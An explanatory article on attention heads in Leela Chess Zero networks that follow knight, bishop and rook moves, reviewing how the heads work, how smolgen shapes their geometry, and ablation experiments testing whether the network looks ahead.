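# Piece movement heads in Leela Chess Zero: attention that follows how knights, bishops and rooks move

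## Leela's network and how its attention heads work

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or Leela) is an open-source chess engine that uses a neural network to choose its moves. An attention head is a neural network component that passes information from some parts of the input to others. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues reported in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that many attention heads in one of Leela's networks link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. They called these piece movement heads and, by inspecting heads one at a time, counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads among the network's 360.

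### The engine and the network inside it

Lc0 began as a re-creation of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. Its network takes a position and returns a policy, which is a probability for every legal move, and a value, which is the chance of a win, a draw or a loss. In a normal game the engine doesn't play straight from the policy. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations and consults the network once for each new position it reaches. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, write out the rule that steers the search. At each position in the tree, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

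$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $P_a$ is the policy's probability for the move, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $T$ is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, $Q_a$ is the average value of the positions found below the move, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. The search visits moves with a high policy probability early. If the positions below a move turn out to be bad, $Q_a$ falls and the search turns to other moves. When the search stops, the engine plays the most visited move.

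This combination is very strong. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists three online tournaments that Lc0 won with transformer networks against fields that included Stockfish, usually considered the best engine in the world. An engine with a search tree looks ahead regardless of what its network computes, so the interpretability studies leave the search out. They run the network once on a position and examine that single pass. Any look-ahead they find, meaning any use of representations of future moves to choose the current one, must come from the network itself.

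The network alone still plays well. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that chose its moves using only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network. It reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans.

Jenner and colleagues studied a network called T82-768x15x24h, or T82, which uses 768 numbers to represent each square and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. They put its size at 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues, working on the same network, say about 95 million. T82 was the strongest officially supported Lc0 network when Jenner and colleagues began their project, but newer ones such as BT4 are now stronger. It was trained on games that an earlier network had played using search, and its policy had to match how strongly the search favored each move. A network that could work out a few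 moves in one pass would presumably match the search better, which is one reason to look for look-ahead in T82.

### Squares as tokens

T82 is a transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer represents each token in its input as a vector, which each layer updates in turn. Tokens in a language model are words or pieces of words, but in T82 they are the 64 squares of the chessboard. This makes the network easier to interpret, because its vectors and attention correspond to places on the board. For example, we can examine what the vector for g6 contains after layer 10, or how much g6 attends to h4.

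Earlier Leela networks were convolutional, so each step updated a square's representation from the squares next to it. Lc0's *Transformer Progress*, the developers' account of the switch to transformers, notes that information about a piece on h8 in such a network needs at least seven steps to reach a1, although a bishop or queen covers the distance in one move. In a transformer, a1 can read from h8 directly. Attention in T82 also runs in both directions, so any square can read from any other, whereas each token in a GPT-style language model can read only from itself and earlier tokens.

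The input for each square records the piece on it, if any, along with castling rights and similar facts about the position. It also includes a positional code based on how chess pieces move. A learned linear map turns this input into the square's first 768-number vector. The encoding labels pieces as belonging to the side to move or the opponent, rather than as white or black, and turns the board so that the side to move always sits at the same end. T82 therefore doesn't have to learn separately that Black's play mirrors White's, and "forward" for the attention heads is always the direction in which the side to move advances.

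The original T82 takes the seven preceding positions as input along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues' experiments alter the board, so each altered position would have needed an invented history. A blank or made-up history usually changed the output little, but in some positions it changed the output a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They fine-tuned the network to use only the current board, and the result matched the original in strength. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same fine-tuned version. Sandmann and colleagues used the original for most of their work and recovered each puzzle's real history by replaying the game it came from.

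At its output, T82 scores each move by its source square, where the piece starts, and its target square, where it lands. A small network converts each square's final vector into a "source" vector and a "target" vector. A move's score, or logit, is the dot product of the source vector at its source square and the target vector at its target square. The scores for all pairs of squares form a 64 × 64 table. The network removes the illegal moves, and a softmax turns the remaining scores into probabilities. Pawn promotions need some extra computation.

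The logit for moving a knight to g6 depends on the final vectors of only two squares, the one the knight is leaving and g6. If the move is good only because of something that will happen on h4, information about it has to reach one of those two squares by the end of the last layer to raise the move's logit. Jenner and colleagues guessed from this that the middle layers of T82 would also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

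### What one attention head computes

Each layer of T82 has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. The feed-forward step treats every square separately, so squares exchange information only in the attention step. The computation below follows the standard form set out for chess in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024).

A head starts from the current vector of every square and multiplies it by three learned matrices. Each square thereby gets a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, all of length $d$, which is 32 in T82. Take a square $i$ that is to receive information, the query square, and a square $j$ that might supply it, the key square. The head first computes a score for the pair:

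$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}$$

The dot product compares the contents of the two squares and is large when the query at $i$ aligns with the key at $j$. The second term, $B_{ij}$, is added for each pair of positions. In T82, a module named smolgen computes it from the whole board, separately for each head. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues call it Geometric Attention Bias.

Next, a softmax turns the scores for one query square into weights:

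$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all 64 squares, so the weights for a given query square are positive and add up to 1. Finally the head adds up the value vectors of all the key squares in proportion to those weights:

$$z_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

For each square, the layer joins the outputs of its 24 heads end to end, which gives 24 × 32 = 768 numbers. It passes these through one more linear map and adds the result to the square's existing vector. Later layers use the updated vectors, so information can travel in stages. For example, if one layer moves information from c4 to e5, the next can move it from e5 to g6.

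The 64 × 64 table of weights $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention pattern. It has 4,096 entries, so T82 computes about 1.5 million of them for each position across its 360 heads. Researchers who call a head a knight head are describing this table.

A head's attention pattern determines where the information at a square comes from, while the value vectors determine what that information is. Two heads could have identical knight-shaped patterns but do different jobs, with one passing along the type of piece on the key square and the other passing along whether that square is defended. The value vector $v_j$ depends only on the key square, so every square that attends to h4 in a given head receives the same content, scaled by that square's attention weight on h4.

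### A knight head at g6

A knight on g6 can reach six squares: e5, e7, f4, f8, h4 and h8. In an idealised knight head, the row of the table for query square g6 has all its weight on those six. If the weight is spread evenly, each gets one sixth. This definition doesn't require a knight to be on g6 or anywhere else on the board.

A softmax never produces an exact zero, but a modest difference in scores can bring a weight close to it. Suppose the six knight squares score 5 points higher than the other 58, which all score the same. Each knight square then gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the weight of any other square, and together the six take about 94% of the total. A position term alone could produce this pattern, regardless of where the pieces are.

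Now suppose a rook stands on h4, and the dot product between g6's query and h4's key adds another 2 points. The weight on h4 rises to about 58%, the other five knight squares share 39%, and the remaining 58 squares are left with 3%. The head still looks like a knight head, since nearly all the weight sits a knight's move away, but it now also picks out a particular piece among the candidates. (These scores are invented for the illustration; they are not measurements from T82.)

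In the table, the row for g6 lists what g6 receives from other squares, and the column for g6 lists what they receive from it. Knight moves are reversible, so in the idealised head the six squares that send information to g6 also receive information from it, but the weights differ. A knight on h8 has only two moves, to f7 and g6, so h8 puts half of its attention on g6. A knight on e5 has eight moves, so e5 puts only an eighth of its attention there. The distinction between rows and columns matters for the experiments because stopping a square from receiving information is a different intervention from stopping it from sending information.

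### Terms used in the experiments

An attention pattern shows that information could flow along a route, but not whether the network's choice of move depends on that route. Researchers test that by interfering with the computation and measuring the effect on the output.

They do this mostly on chess puzzles with one clearly best continuation. A *move* here means one turn by one player, which chess programmers call a ply. The *principal variation* is the best line for both sides from a given position. In Jenner and colleagues' running example, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate. The 1st move's target square is g6 and the 3rd move's is h4.

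The usual measure of damage is the fall in the *log odds* of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability $p$, its log odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and log odds of 0. If the log odds then fall by 1.5, the odds become $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$, which is a probability of about 18%. The same fall takes a move from 90% only to about 67%. Log odds suit a softmax output because they equal the move's own logit minus a term that depends only on the other moves' logits. Adding a fixed amount to the move's logit therefore shifts its log odds by that amount, whatever the starting probability.

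*Zero-ablation* means setting a quantity inside the network to zero, either a head's whole output or a single attention weight, and letting the rest of the pass run. Setting the weight from query square g6 to key square h4 to zero removes h4's term from the sum $z_i$ at g6, so g6 receives nothing from h4 through that head. Other heads can still carry information between the two squares. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that zero-ablation is easy to implement but typically puts a network into a state unlike those that occur in training. Some loss of performance may therefore come from general disruption, so a zero-ablation needs to be compared with similar ablations elsewhere.

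*Activation patching* replaces an activation inside the network with one computed on another position. The researcher runs the network on the original, "clean" position and on a slightly altered, "corrupted" one, then repeats the clean run with one activation replaced by its corrupted counterpart. If the probability of the correct move falls sharply, the original activation held something the network needed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes this procedure, which finds the activations whose replacement breaks the behaviour, from the reverse, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find those that restore it. Jenner and colleagues use the first procedure.

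The corrupted position should differ from the original in only a few ways, because otherwise almost every activation differs and the test singles out nothing. Jenner and colleagues generated several hundred small edits per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or shifting one other piece. They kept an edit only if it cut T82's probability for the previously best move to below 10% while barely changing the output of a far weaker network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded edits that made the position much better for the player, since these often created a stronger alternative move, such as capturing an exposed queen. From the remaining edits, they used the one that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. Patching between the original and edited positions points to the parts of T82 that respond to details with little effect on the weak network's output.

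## What the attention patterns look like and where their geometry comes from

Jenner and colleagues counted 78 piece movement heads in T82, a little over a fifth of all its heads. They are spread fairly evenly across the layers, averaging about five per layer. The researchers judged the patterns by eye in randomly chosen positions. Each published example shows one random query square in one puzzle, with the other squares shaded by attention weight. Fixing the key square and varying the query square gave similar pictures.

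They set no numerical threshold, so it's unclear how much weight had to fall on knight squares before a head counted as a knight head. They also report no comparison between raters. A threshold would have to differ by piece. A head that spread its attention evenly over the whole board would put 22% of its weight a rook's move away and only 8% a knight's move away, so half the weight on knight squares is much stronger evidence of a movement head than half on rook squares. Explicit rules are possible, since Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored learned movement features in BT4 by precision and recall in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*.

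In the June 2024 first version of their paper, Jenner and colleagues gave the three counts without discussing queens, kings or pawns. In the conference version, they add that they saw weaker signs of heads for other pieces and left them out. King heads were hard to study because few of the puzzles begin with a king move. Pawns advance in one way and capture in another, and different heads seem to cover the two. They found at most a handful of queen heads, and suspect that T82 handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, since a queen's moves are exactly a rook's plus a bishop's and each layer combines the outputs of all its heads.

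### Attention maps in newer networks

The Lc0 team published attention maps of BT4 in a February 2024 post. BT4 has 15 layers, like T82, but 32 heads in each. The team says most heads match the moves of one type of piece, and lists rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and kings. The main illustration shows four heads, two from layer 4 and one each from layers 5 and 13, but the post includes no count of the heads that match a piece's moves.

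The weights in these maps tend to fade with distance from the query square. A rook head reading into a1 would then give a2 more weight than a8, whereas an idealised head would divide its attention evenly. Fading also makes some heads harder to classify by eye. Both a king and a queen can move to adjacent squares, so a queen-shaped pattern that fades quickly looks much like a king head.

The layer 13 head instead attends to the enemy pieces that can move to the query square, which requires information about what is on the board as well as the distance between squares.

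Monroe and Chalmers looked at the attention maps of CF-240M, a chess transformer with 243 million parameters and the same number of layers and heads as BT4. They also found that most heads follow the movement of one piece, either a bishop, knight, rook or king. The maps hardly changed between positions. A knight head kept its pattern even when there were no knights left on the board.

Among the other heads in CF-240M, one in layer 1 always attends to the opponent's queen, one in layer 2 to squares of the same color as the query square, and one in layer 15 to all the opponent's pieces about equally. A head in layer 11 attends to pieces that can move to the query square, like the layer 13 head in BT4. Monroe and Chalmers found heads like this last one in models of several sizes, but only in the second half of the layers. They suggest that these heads rely on information about piece movement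 that earlier layers have gathered.

Monroe and Chalmers report that proximity has little effect on the weights in CF-240M, while the Lc0 team saw weights fade with distance in BT4. Both reports describe pictures, so the difference could come from which heads each team looked at. It could also come from how the networks represent position. BT4 uses smolgen, which can weaken long-range links when pawns block the board, while CF-240M has learned vectors for each pair of squares that stay the same in every board position.

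It's also hard to say whether "most heads" in these networks and a fifth of the heads in T82 reflect a real difference between the networks. Both newer descriptions include king heads, which Jenner and colleagues left out, and none of the three studies states its criterion for counting a head.

Some attention patterns in BT4 have no obvious chess meaning. In around half of the heads in layer 12, every query square attends to b2, b4 and a3. The Lc0 team guesses that these three squares store information about the whole board and relay it to the other squares.

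### The knight on d4

Head 4 in layer 10 of BT4 generally attends to enemy pieces that can move to the query square, but the Lc0 team also published an example where it attends to one that can't. The query square is f6, and the head gives weight to a knight on d4. The two squares are two files and two ranks apart, so a bishop could make the move but a knight can't.

The team proposes that the head follows a shortcut, attending to squares that meet two conditions:

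- The square is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move from the query square.
- It holds a type of piece that, according to the information already stored at the query square, can move there.

In the example, Black has a knight and a bishop that can reach f6, and f6's vector presumably encodes this. The head then attends to black knights and bishops at a knight's, bishop's or rook's distance from f6. It matches piece type and distance separately, so it attends to the knight on d4, which shares a diagonal with f6, even though knights don't move diagonally.

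A head can easily make a mistake like this because it computes each score by adding a position term to a dot product. Suppose the position term depends only on geometry and the dot product only on piece type. Compare two correct cases, a knight a knight's move away and a bishop a bishop's move away, with two mistaken ones, a knight a bishop's move away and a bishop a knight's move away. The scores in each pair add up the same four terms, one for each piece and one for each distance, so both pairs have the same total. The head therefore can't score both correct cases above both mistaken ones.

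A real head has some ways around this, because its query and key vectors can also carry location and smolgen's position term depends on the board. But a head that handles only one piece avoids the problem altogether. If it favors both knights and squares a knight's move away, its highest scores go to knights on those squares. This may be one reason networks develop separate heads for different pieces.

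The shortcut is still a guess based on a single map. If it is right, f6 should stop attending to the knight on d4 when the black knight that can actually reach f6 is removed. The post doesn't report such a test.

### Empty-board moves and legal moves

The phrase "piece movement" is ambiguous, as the d4 example also shows. It can mean the squares a piece could reach on an empty board, which depend only on the piece and where it stands, or the piece's legal moves, which also depend on the rest of the position. At the start of a game, the rook on a1 could reach 14 squares on an empty board but has no legal moves, while the knight on b1 could reach three and has two legal moves. The two sets of squares can be very different for bishops and rooks, but they are nearly the same for knights because, apart from rules about check, only a friendly piece on the landing square can block a knight's move.

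Jenner and colleagues describe their heads' attention patterns as closely resembling legal moves, but they don't report whether the attention weight in T82's rook heads drops beyond a blocking piece. The static maps in CF-240M follow how pieces move on an empty board. The later heads that pick out pieces able to reach a square match legal moves more closely, but the layer 10 head in BT4 shows that the match is only approximate.

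Empty-board geometry is arguably the more useful kind for look-ahead. In the running example, White's rook goes from d4 to h4 on the 3rd move. When the network evaluates the starting position, there is no rook on h4, so a head restricted to current legal moves could not link h4 to the squares a rook there might attack. A rook head links them even when no rook is on h4.

### What T82's input already contains

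T82's positional encoding already contains part of this geometry, so the network doesn't have to learn all of it. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) gives the encoding's exact form. Each square $i$ has a code of 64 numbers, one for each square $j$. The number is 1 if some piece could move from $i$ to $j$ in one move, ignoring what is on the board, 0 if none could, and −1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same square. The network joins this code to the 112 numbers describing the pieces and the state of the game.

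The code for g6 has 29 ones, 34 zeros and a single −1. The ones are the six knight squares, nine bishop squares and 14 rook squares. Queen, king and pawn moves add nothing, since they all run along the same lines as a rook's or a bishop's. The same count over the whole board gives these totals, shown beside Jenner and colleagues' head counts:

| Piece | Squares reachable from g6 | Ordered pairs of squares on an empty board | Share of all 4,096 pairs | Heads counted in T82 |
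|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 6 | 336 | 8.2% | 22 |
| Bishop | 9 | 560 | 13.7% | 27 |
| Rook | 14 | 896 | 21.9% | 29 |
| All three | 29 | 1,792 | 43.8% | 78 |

The encoding marks all 1,792 pairs with the same number, so g6's code does not distinguish h4, a knight's move away, from g1, a rook's move away. T82 had to learn that distinction in training, and a knight head has to exclude 1,456 of the marked pairs. The encoding also gives every square a unique label, because the −1 is in a different position for each square. Once a network can tell the squares apart, it can in principle learn any relation between them. Jenner and colleagues similarly say that the exact choice of encoding probably matters little, since a learned map processes it immediately.

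BT4 has no such table of moves. It learns its positional embedding during training, as does CF-240M. Since both networks developed piece movement heads, a network can learn the geometry without a hand-written list of which squares are a move apart. Training still provides plenty of evidence about how pieces move, because the network has to predict a distribution over legal moves in millions of games. But the comparison doesn't show how much the encoding helps T82, because the networks differ in many other ways and none of these studies retrained T82 without the encoding.

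### How smolgen builds the position term

The Lc0 developers designed their attention around the idea that distance on a chessboard should reflect how pieces move. Two squares a rook's move apart are close in this sense, even if they are at opposite ends of a file. Their first version gave every head a learned 64 × 64 table to add to its attention scores, which could hold a knight pattern or any other fixed pattern. The developers report that these tables made the network play as if it were 50% larger, with almost no loss of speed.

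A fixed table can't change with the position, though. A link between a1 and a8 matters more when the a-file is open than when pawns block it. Smolgen therefore computes a new table for each head every time the network runs. The sizes below come from the Lc0 team's description and vary with network size.

1. A linear map reduces each of the 64 square vectors to 32 numbers.
2. Smolgen joins these end to end, which gives 2,048 numbers, and a second map compresses them to 256. These 256 numbers summarise the whole position.
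3. A separate map for each head turns the summary into 256 numbers for that head.
4. A 256 × 4,096 matrix turns those into 4,096 numbers, one for each pair of query square and key square. These make up the head's position term.

The developers estimate that smolgen was worth another 50% in network size and cost about 10% in speed.

The matrix in the last step is the same for every head in every layer. Monroe and colleagues point out that this design, their Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), amounts to mixing a set of templates. If $T^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th template, itself a 64 × 64 table, then a head's position term is

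$$B_{ij} = \sum_{m} c_m\, T^{(m)}_{ij}$$

The templates stay fixed after training, but the coefficients $c_m$ differ from head to head and depend on the current position. They can be negative, so a head can subtract one template from another. With 256 templates, for instance, a head doesn't need its own knight table if some combination of the templates produces one.

This sharing might help explain why T82's piece movement heads appear at all depths. Once the templates can express knight moves, heads in layers 2 and 13 can both use them by learning suitable coefficients. Nobody has tested this on T82. Jenner and colleagues studied the combined attention patterns and chose not to separate smolgen's contribution from that of the dot products.

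Monroe and colleagues tested how much the position term helps. They trained small networks of about 4 million parameters to imitate Lc0's search, using three ways to represent position. The simplest adds a learned vector to each square. A relative bias gives each head one number for each combination of horizontal and vertical displacement, 225 in all. A knight's moves are eight of those displacements, so a relative bias can already express a knight pattern. The relative bias gained 40 Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, over the simplest method, and the third method, GAB, gained 83, each with a margin of error of 18.

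This suggests that fixed geometry helps and that GAB improves on it. The extra gain may come from GAB adapting to the position, from its ability to treat the same displacement differently in different parts of the board, or from its slightly larger network. But when the task was to predict human moves, the relative bias did no better than the simplest method, at 54.6% accuracy against 54.7%, while GAB reached 55.4%.

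### Separating position from content in Maia-3

The position term and the dot product are separate until the head adds them, so researchers can measure each one. Monroe and colleagues did this in Maia-3, their family of networks trained to predict human moves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, describes the two parts as "geometric" and "semantic" attention.

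In one example, the query square is c1, which holds a white rook. The dot products pick out important pieces around the board, and GAB picks out squares a rook's move away. Added together, they direct attention to a pinned black knight on c5, an important piece that is a rook's move from c1.

To see whether this division holds more generally, they computed both parts on 30,000 positions from online blitz games. They compared rows of scores, one row per query square, using two measures. The first is the average correlation between rows for the same head and query square in two different positions. The second is the average correlation between rows for two different query squares in the same head and position.

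| Average correlation between rows | GAB | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different query squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

GAB's row for g6 looks much the same from game to game and nothing like its row for g5. Within a position, the dot product gives nearly the same row for every query square, as if marking the pieces worth attending to from anywhere, and these pieces change from game to game.

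A perfect rook head would be a fixed table that gives 1 to every square a rook's move away and 0 to the rest. It would score exactly 1 on the first measure and about −0.02 on the second, so GAB comes fairly close on both.

The correlations show that GAB's patterns are specific to each square and fairly stable, but they don't show that the patterns follow chess moves, because a head in which every square attended only to itself would get the same two correlations. The maps show that many of the patterns do follow chess moves. The correlations are also averages over all of Maia-3's heads, so they don't isolate piece movement heads, and they don't measure which part of the attention score is larger and therefore dominates the final weights. The same division could hold in T82, whose scores have the same two parts, but these measurements come from a different network trained on a different task.

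A GAB correlation of 0.770 also means that the bias can vary between positions. Monroe and colleagues illustrate this with a head labelled L14H11 in Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network they trained for Lc0. The head's bias covers a wide range of piece movement early in the game and shifts to squares a king's move away late in the game. This shift suits the endgame, when few pieces remain and kings become active. It also fits their broader finding that GAB responds mostly to features of the whole position, such as the stage of the game, and less to where individual pieces stand.

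L14H11 would be hard to classify in a count like the one for T82. In CF-240M, where the position vectors never change, a head that looks like a knight head in one position will probably look like one in the next. T82 has smolgen, so some of its heads could change between positions, as L14H11 does. Someone inspecting a handful of random positions might then assign such a head to the wrong piece or miss it, and the risk is greatest for king heads if they act as king heads only in endgames.

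## What happens when the heads are cut off from a future move's square

Jenner and colleagues suspected that T82 uses its piece movement heads to work out the consequences of future moves. For example, if a knight will land on a square on the 3rd move, the network may use its knight heads to find what a knight there would do. They tested this by cutting the heads off from that square and measuring how far the log odds of the correct move fell.

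In an earlier experiment, patching the 3rd move's target square in layer 10 with activations from a slightly altered position lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the 1st move's target and the altered square, averaged only 0.55. The 3rd move's target square therefore holds information that T82 uses, but this result doesn't show where that information goes.

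### The puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each is a position from a human game with a single winning move, and comes with a principal variation of at least three moves. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- T82 gives at least 50% to every move the player has to find.
- The weak network with 390,000 parameters gives none of those moves more than 10%.
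- The weak network gives the opponent's reply on the 2nd move at least 50%, so the reply is fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set. The researchers chose the thresholds by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them to improve later results.

Filtering also raised the share of puzzles whose 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. These are usually sacrifices, in which the player moves a piece to a square and the opponent captures it there, as happens to the knight on g6 in the running example. The weak network probably misses sacrifices more often than other winning moves, which would explain the increase.

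For the piece movement experiment, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose principal variation is longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the 3rd move. Most lines have only three moves, two by the player and one by the opponent, so this excludes most of the dataset. The paper doesn't give the subset's size, but reports that every experiment of this type used at least several thousand puzzles.

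### Cutting off h4

In the running example, Black's capture on g6 opens the h-file, so White's rook can move from d4 to h4 and checkmate the king on h8.

To test whether T82 uses its rook heads to compute what the rook does on h4, the researchers set every attention weight with h4 as the key square to zero in all the rook heads. No rook head can then carry information from h4 to the king's square, h8. The researchers leave the rest of the network, including the knight and bishop heads, unchanged.

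The one exception is that d4 can still read from h4. T82 may represent a future move on its source and target squares, so cutting the link between d4 and h4 might have stopped it from representing the rook's move at all. A fall in log odds would then have been little evidence of whether T82 works out the move's consequences. The cut also leaves the row for h4 unchanged, so h4 can still receive information from d4 and every other square.

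This puzzle illustrates the method but isn't part of the measured subset, because its line ends in checkmate on the 3rd move.

Jenner and colleagues don't say what they did with puzzles where a queen, king or pawn made the 3rd move, which affects how to read the result. They counted no heads for those pieces, so there was no matching set to cut. They may have dropped these puzzles, in which case the result covers only knight, bishop and rook moves. If they kept them and cut nothing, those puzzles would show no effect and lower the overall figure. They could also have cut both rook and bishop heads for queen moves, but they don't describe doing so.

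The other is whether they rescaled the remaining weights. If h8 gives 40% of its attention to h4 in some head, zeroing that weight leaves a total of 60%, and h8 receives a smaller update than usual. Rescaling would bring the total back to 100% but increase the contribution of every other square. In a related experiment described below, the researchers say they zeroed just one number among 1.5 million. This suggests they didn't rescale, since rescaling would have changed other weights too.

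### The result and its controls

In 60% of the puzzles, cutting the heads off from the future move's square lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

Jenner and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they cut off the same square in the heads for other pieces. For a rook move to h4, for example, they cut the knight and bishop heads' links from h4. In the other, they cut off a random square. Both controls had little effect.

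The control with other pieces is the more informative of the two because it cuts off the same square. The 3rd move's target is likely to be important anyway, since it may hold a piece that the player is about to capture, whereas a random square is often empty and irrelevant. Cutting off the target could therefore do more damage than cutting off a random square, even if T82 never considered the 3rd move. If the square's importance were the whole explanation, though, cutting it off in the other heads should also do damage.

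This control is also a large intervention, affecting 49 knight and bishop heads for a rook move, compared with 29 rook heads in the main experiment. Each of the 64 rows in a head's attention matrix sums to 1, so the columns also sum to 1 on average, whatever the head's geometry. Cutting a column in 49 heads should therefore usually remove more attention than cutting it in 29, so it is hard to attribute the main result to general disruption, the usual concern with zero-ablation.

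The researchers found similar results when they measured the effect on T82's estimate of the chance of winning. This is some evidence that the effect doesn't come from the small network that turns square vectors into move scores, but the two results aren't independent, because both outputs use the same 15 layers.

### A single weight in L12H12

A piece movement head can carry information from h4 to h8, but the choice of the first move depends on g6. A rook head doesn't strongly link squares a knight's move apart, such as h4 and g6. Anything T82 computes about the rook on h4 has to reach g6, or the knight's starting square, by another route.

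Jenner and colleagues found one such route by patching the output of each head in turn. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights had the 1st move's target as its query square and the 3rd move's target as its key square. In the running example, this weight carries information from h4 to g6. They describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

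Setting only that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

L12H12's attention pattern depends heavily on the position, since the attention weight that matters connects different squares in different puzzles. The researchers used this to design a probe, a small model trained to read information from the network's activations. It scores pairs of squares the way an attention head compares queries with keys. Given the first move's target square, the probe identified the third move's target square with 92% accuracy from the activations after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

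The 60% and 10% figures don't show that piece movement heads are six times as important as L12H12, because the two experiments used different sets of puzzles and cut very different numbers of weights. The L12H12 experiment cut one weight. For a rook move, the piece movement experiment cut 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total. Most of these are close to zero anyway, because only 14 squares are a rook's move from any given square. Excluding the source square, about 377 of the weights connect squares that a rook head is supposed to link.

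The rook heads are also spread through all 15 layers. If one fails to pass on information, a later one can normally do so, but the experiment blocks all of them. In the L12H12 experiment, every other head can still carry the same information from h4 to g6, so the result may understate how much T82 depends on that information reaching g6.

### Puzzles without a capture on the same square

All of these effects are weaker when the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares. The overall pattern for the piece movement heads is the same, but the log odds fall less. The 60% figure therefore depends a good deal on sacrifices, which the filter made more common than in ordinary puzzles.

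L12H12 changes more, and in these puzzles zeroing its other 4,095 weights does more damage than zeroing the single weight from the 3rd move's target to the 1st's. Jenner and colleagues considered whether the head instead sends the information to the 2nd move's target, which is normally the same square as the 1st's, but cutting that link had even less effect. They suggest that L12H12 may do a different job in these positions, and that some parts of T82 may specialise in sacrifices. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* later separated puzzles by type to study such differences.

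### What the heads might be carrying

The experiment gives good evidence that T82 depends on information leaving the 3rd move's target through heads that match the moving piece, but it doesn't identify that information. In the running example, h8 might receive something like "a rook can land on h4 next turn", which would fit the researchers' hypothesis well. It might also receive simpler facts about the current position, such as that h4 is empty or that no black piece defends it. A rook head could usefully pass those facts along the h-file without any representation of a future move.

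Researchers could narrow this down by replacing the information instead of deleting it. They could find a similar position in which h4 is still empty and undefended but the rook can't get there, and feed that position's value vector for h4 into the rook heads. If the correct move's log odds fell as much as before, simple facts about h4 would be a poor explanation for the drop. The paper reports no such test.

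The experiment also doesn't show that piece movement heads exist for look-ahead. Any chess network needs to compute which pieces currently attack which squares. Jenner and colleagues expect the heads to have many simpler uses, and expect other heads that don't specialise in one piece to contribute to look-ahead.

The result also covers only puzzles where a weak network fails, T82 succeeds and the opponent's reply is easy to predict. Jenner's informal impression was that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

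### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong offered a different explanation. The network could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. At first it would sometimes suggest the move in positions where it fails. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

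A network like this would also need information from h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can use that square, so cutting h4 off would hurt it just as it hurts T82. The commenter argues that the two kinds of network would differ in situations that never came up in training. If no training game had shown a bishop blocking this checkmate, a network that recognises patterns would miss the defence, while a network that looks ahead would follow the moves to the position with the rook on h4 and find the bishop's reply.

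To separate the two, the commenter proposed training a network both to choose moves and to detect whether a position contains a forced checkmate, with all examples of one tactical pattern removed from the checkmate task. The network would still learn to play the pattern's moves. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the end and recognise the checkmate. The commenter expected it to fail almost every time. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow pattern, but was much less sure about a broad one such as all checkmates on the back rank.

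The commenter had the impression that chess transformers don't learn search, but the exchange contains no experimental results to support this. The commenter had started building a set of positions with surprising solutions to test the question, but had put that work on hold.

Jenner replied that there is no sharp line between the two explanations. A network might memorise the pattern for one set of squares, or recognise it in mirror image with the king on a8. It might learn more generally that the pawn on h7 can't safely capture on g6, whichever piece lands there. As such rules get broader, they eventually become a general method for considering future moves. He guessed that Leela is somewhere in between, and cited the attention heads as mechanisms it uses across many kinds of position. The commenter was not persuaded, and regarded everything on this spectrum as pattern recognition.

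T82 uses the same rook heads wherever the rook is going to land. This supports Jenner on one point, because it would be surprising if T82 had memorised each tactic separately. But the commenter accepted that networks have general circuits for computing whether a piece can reach a square. Rook heads would therefore matter under both accounts, so the ablation doesn't show which is right.

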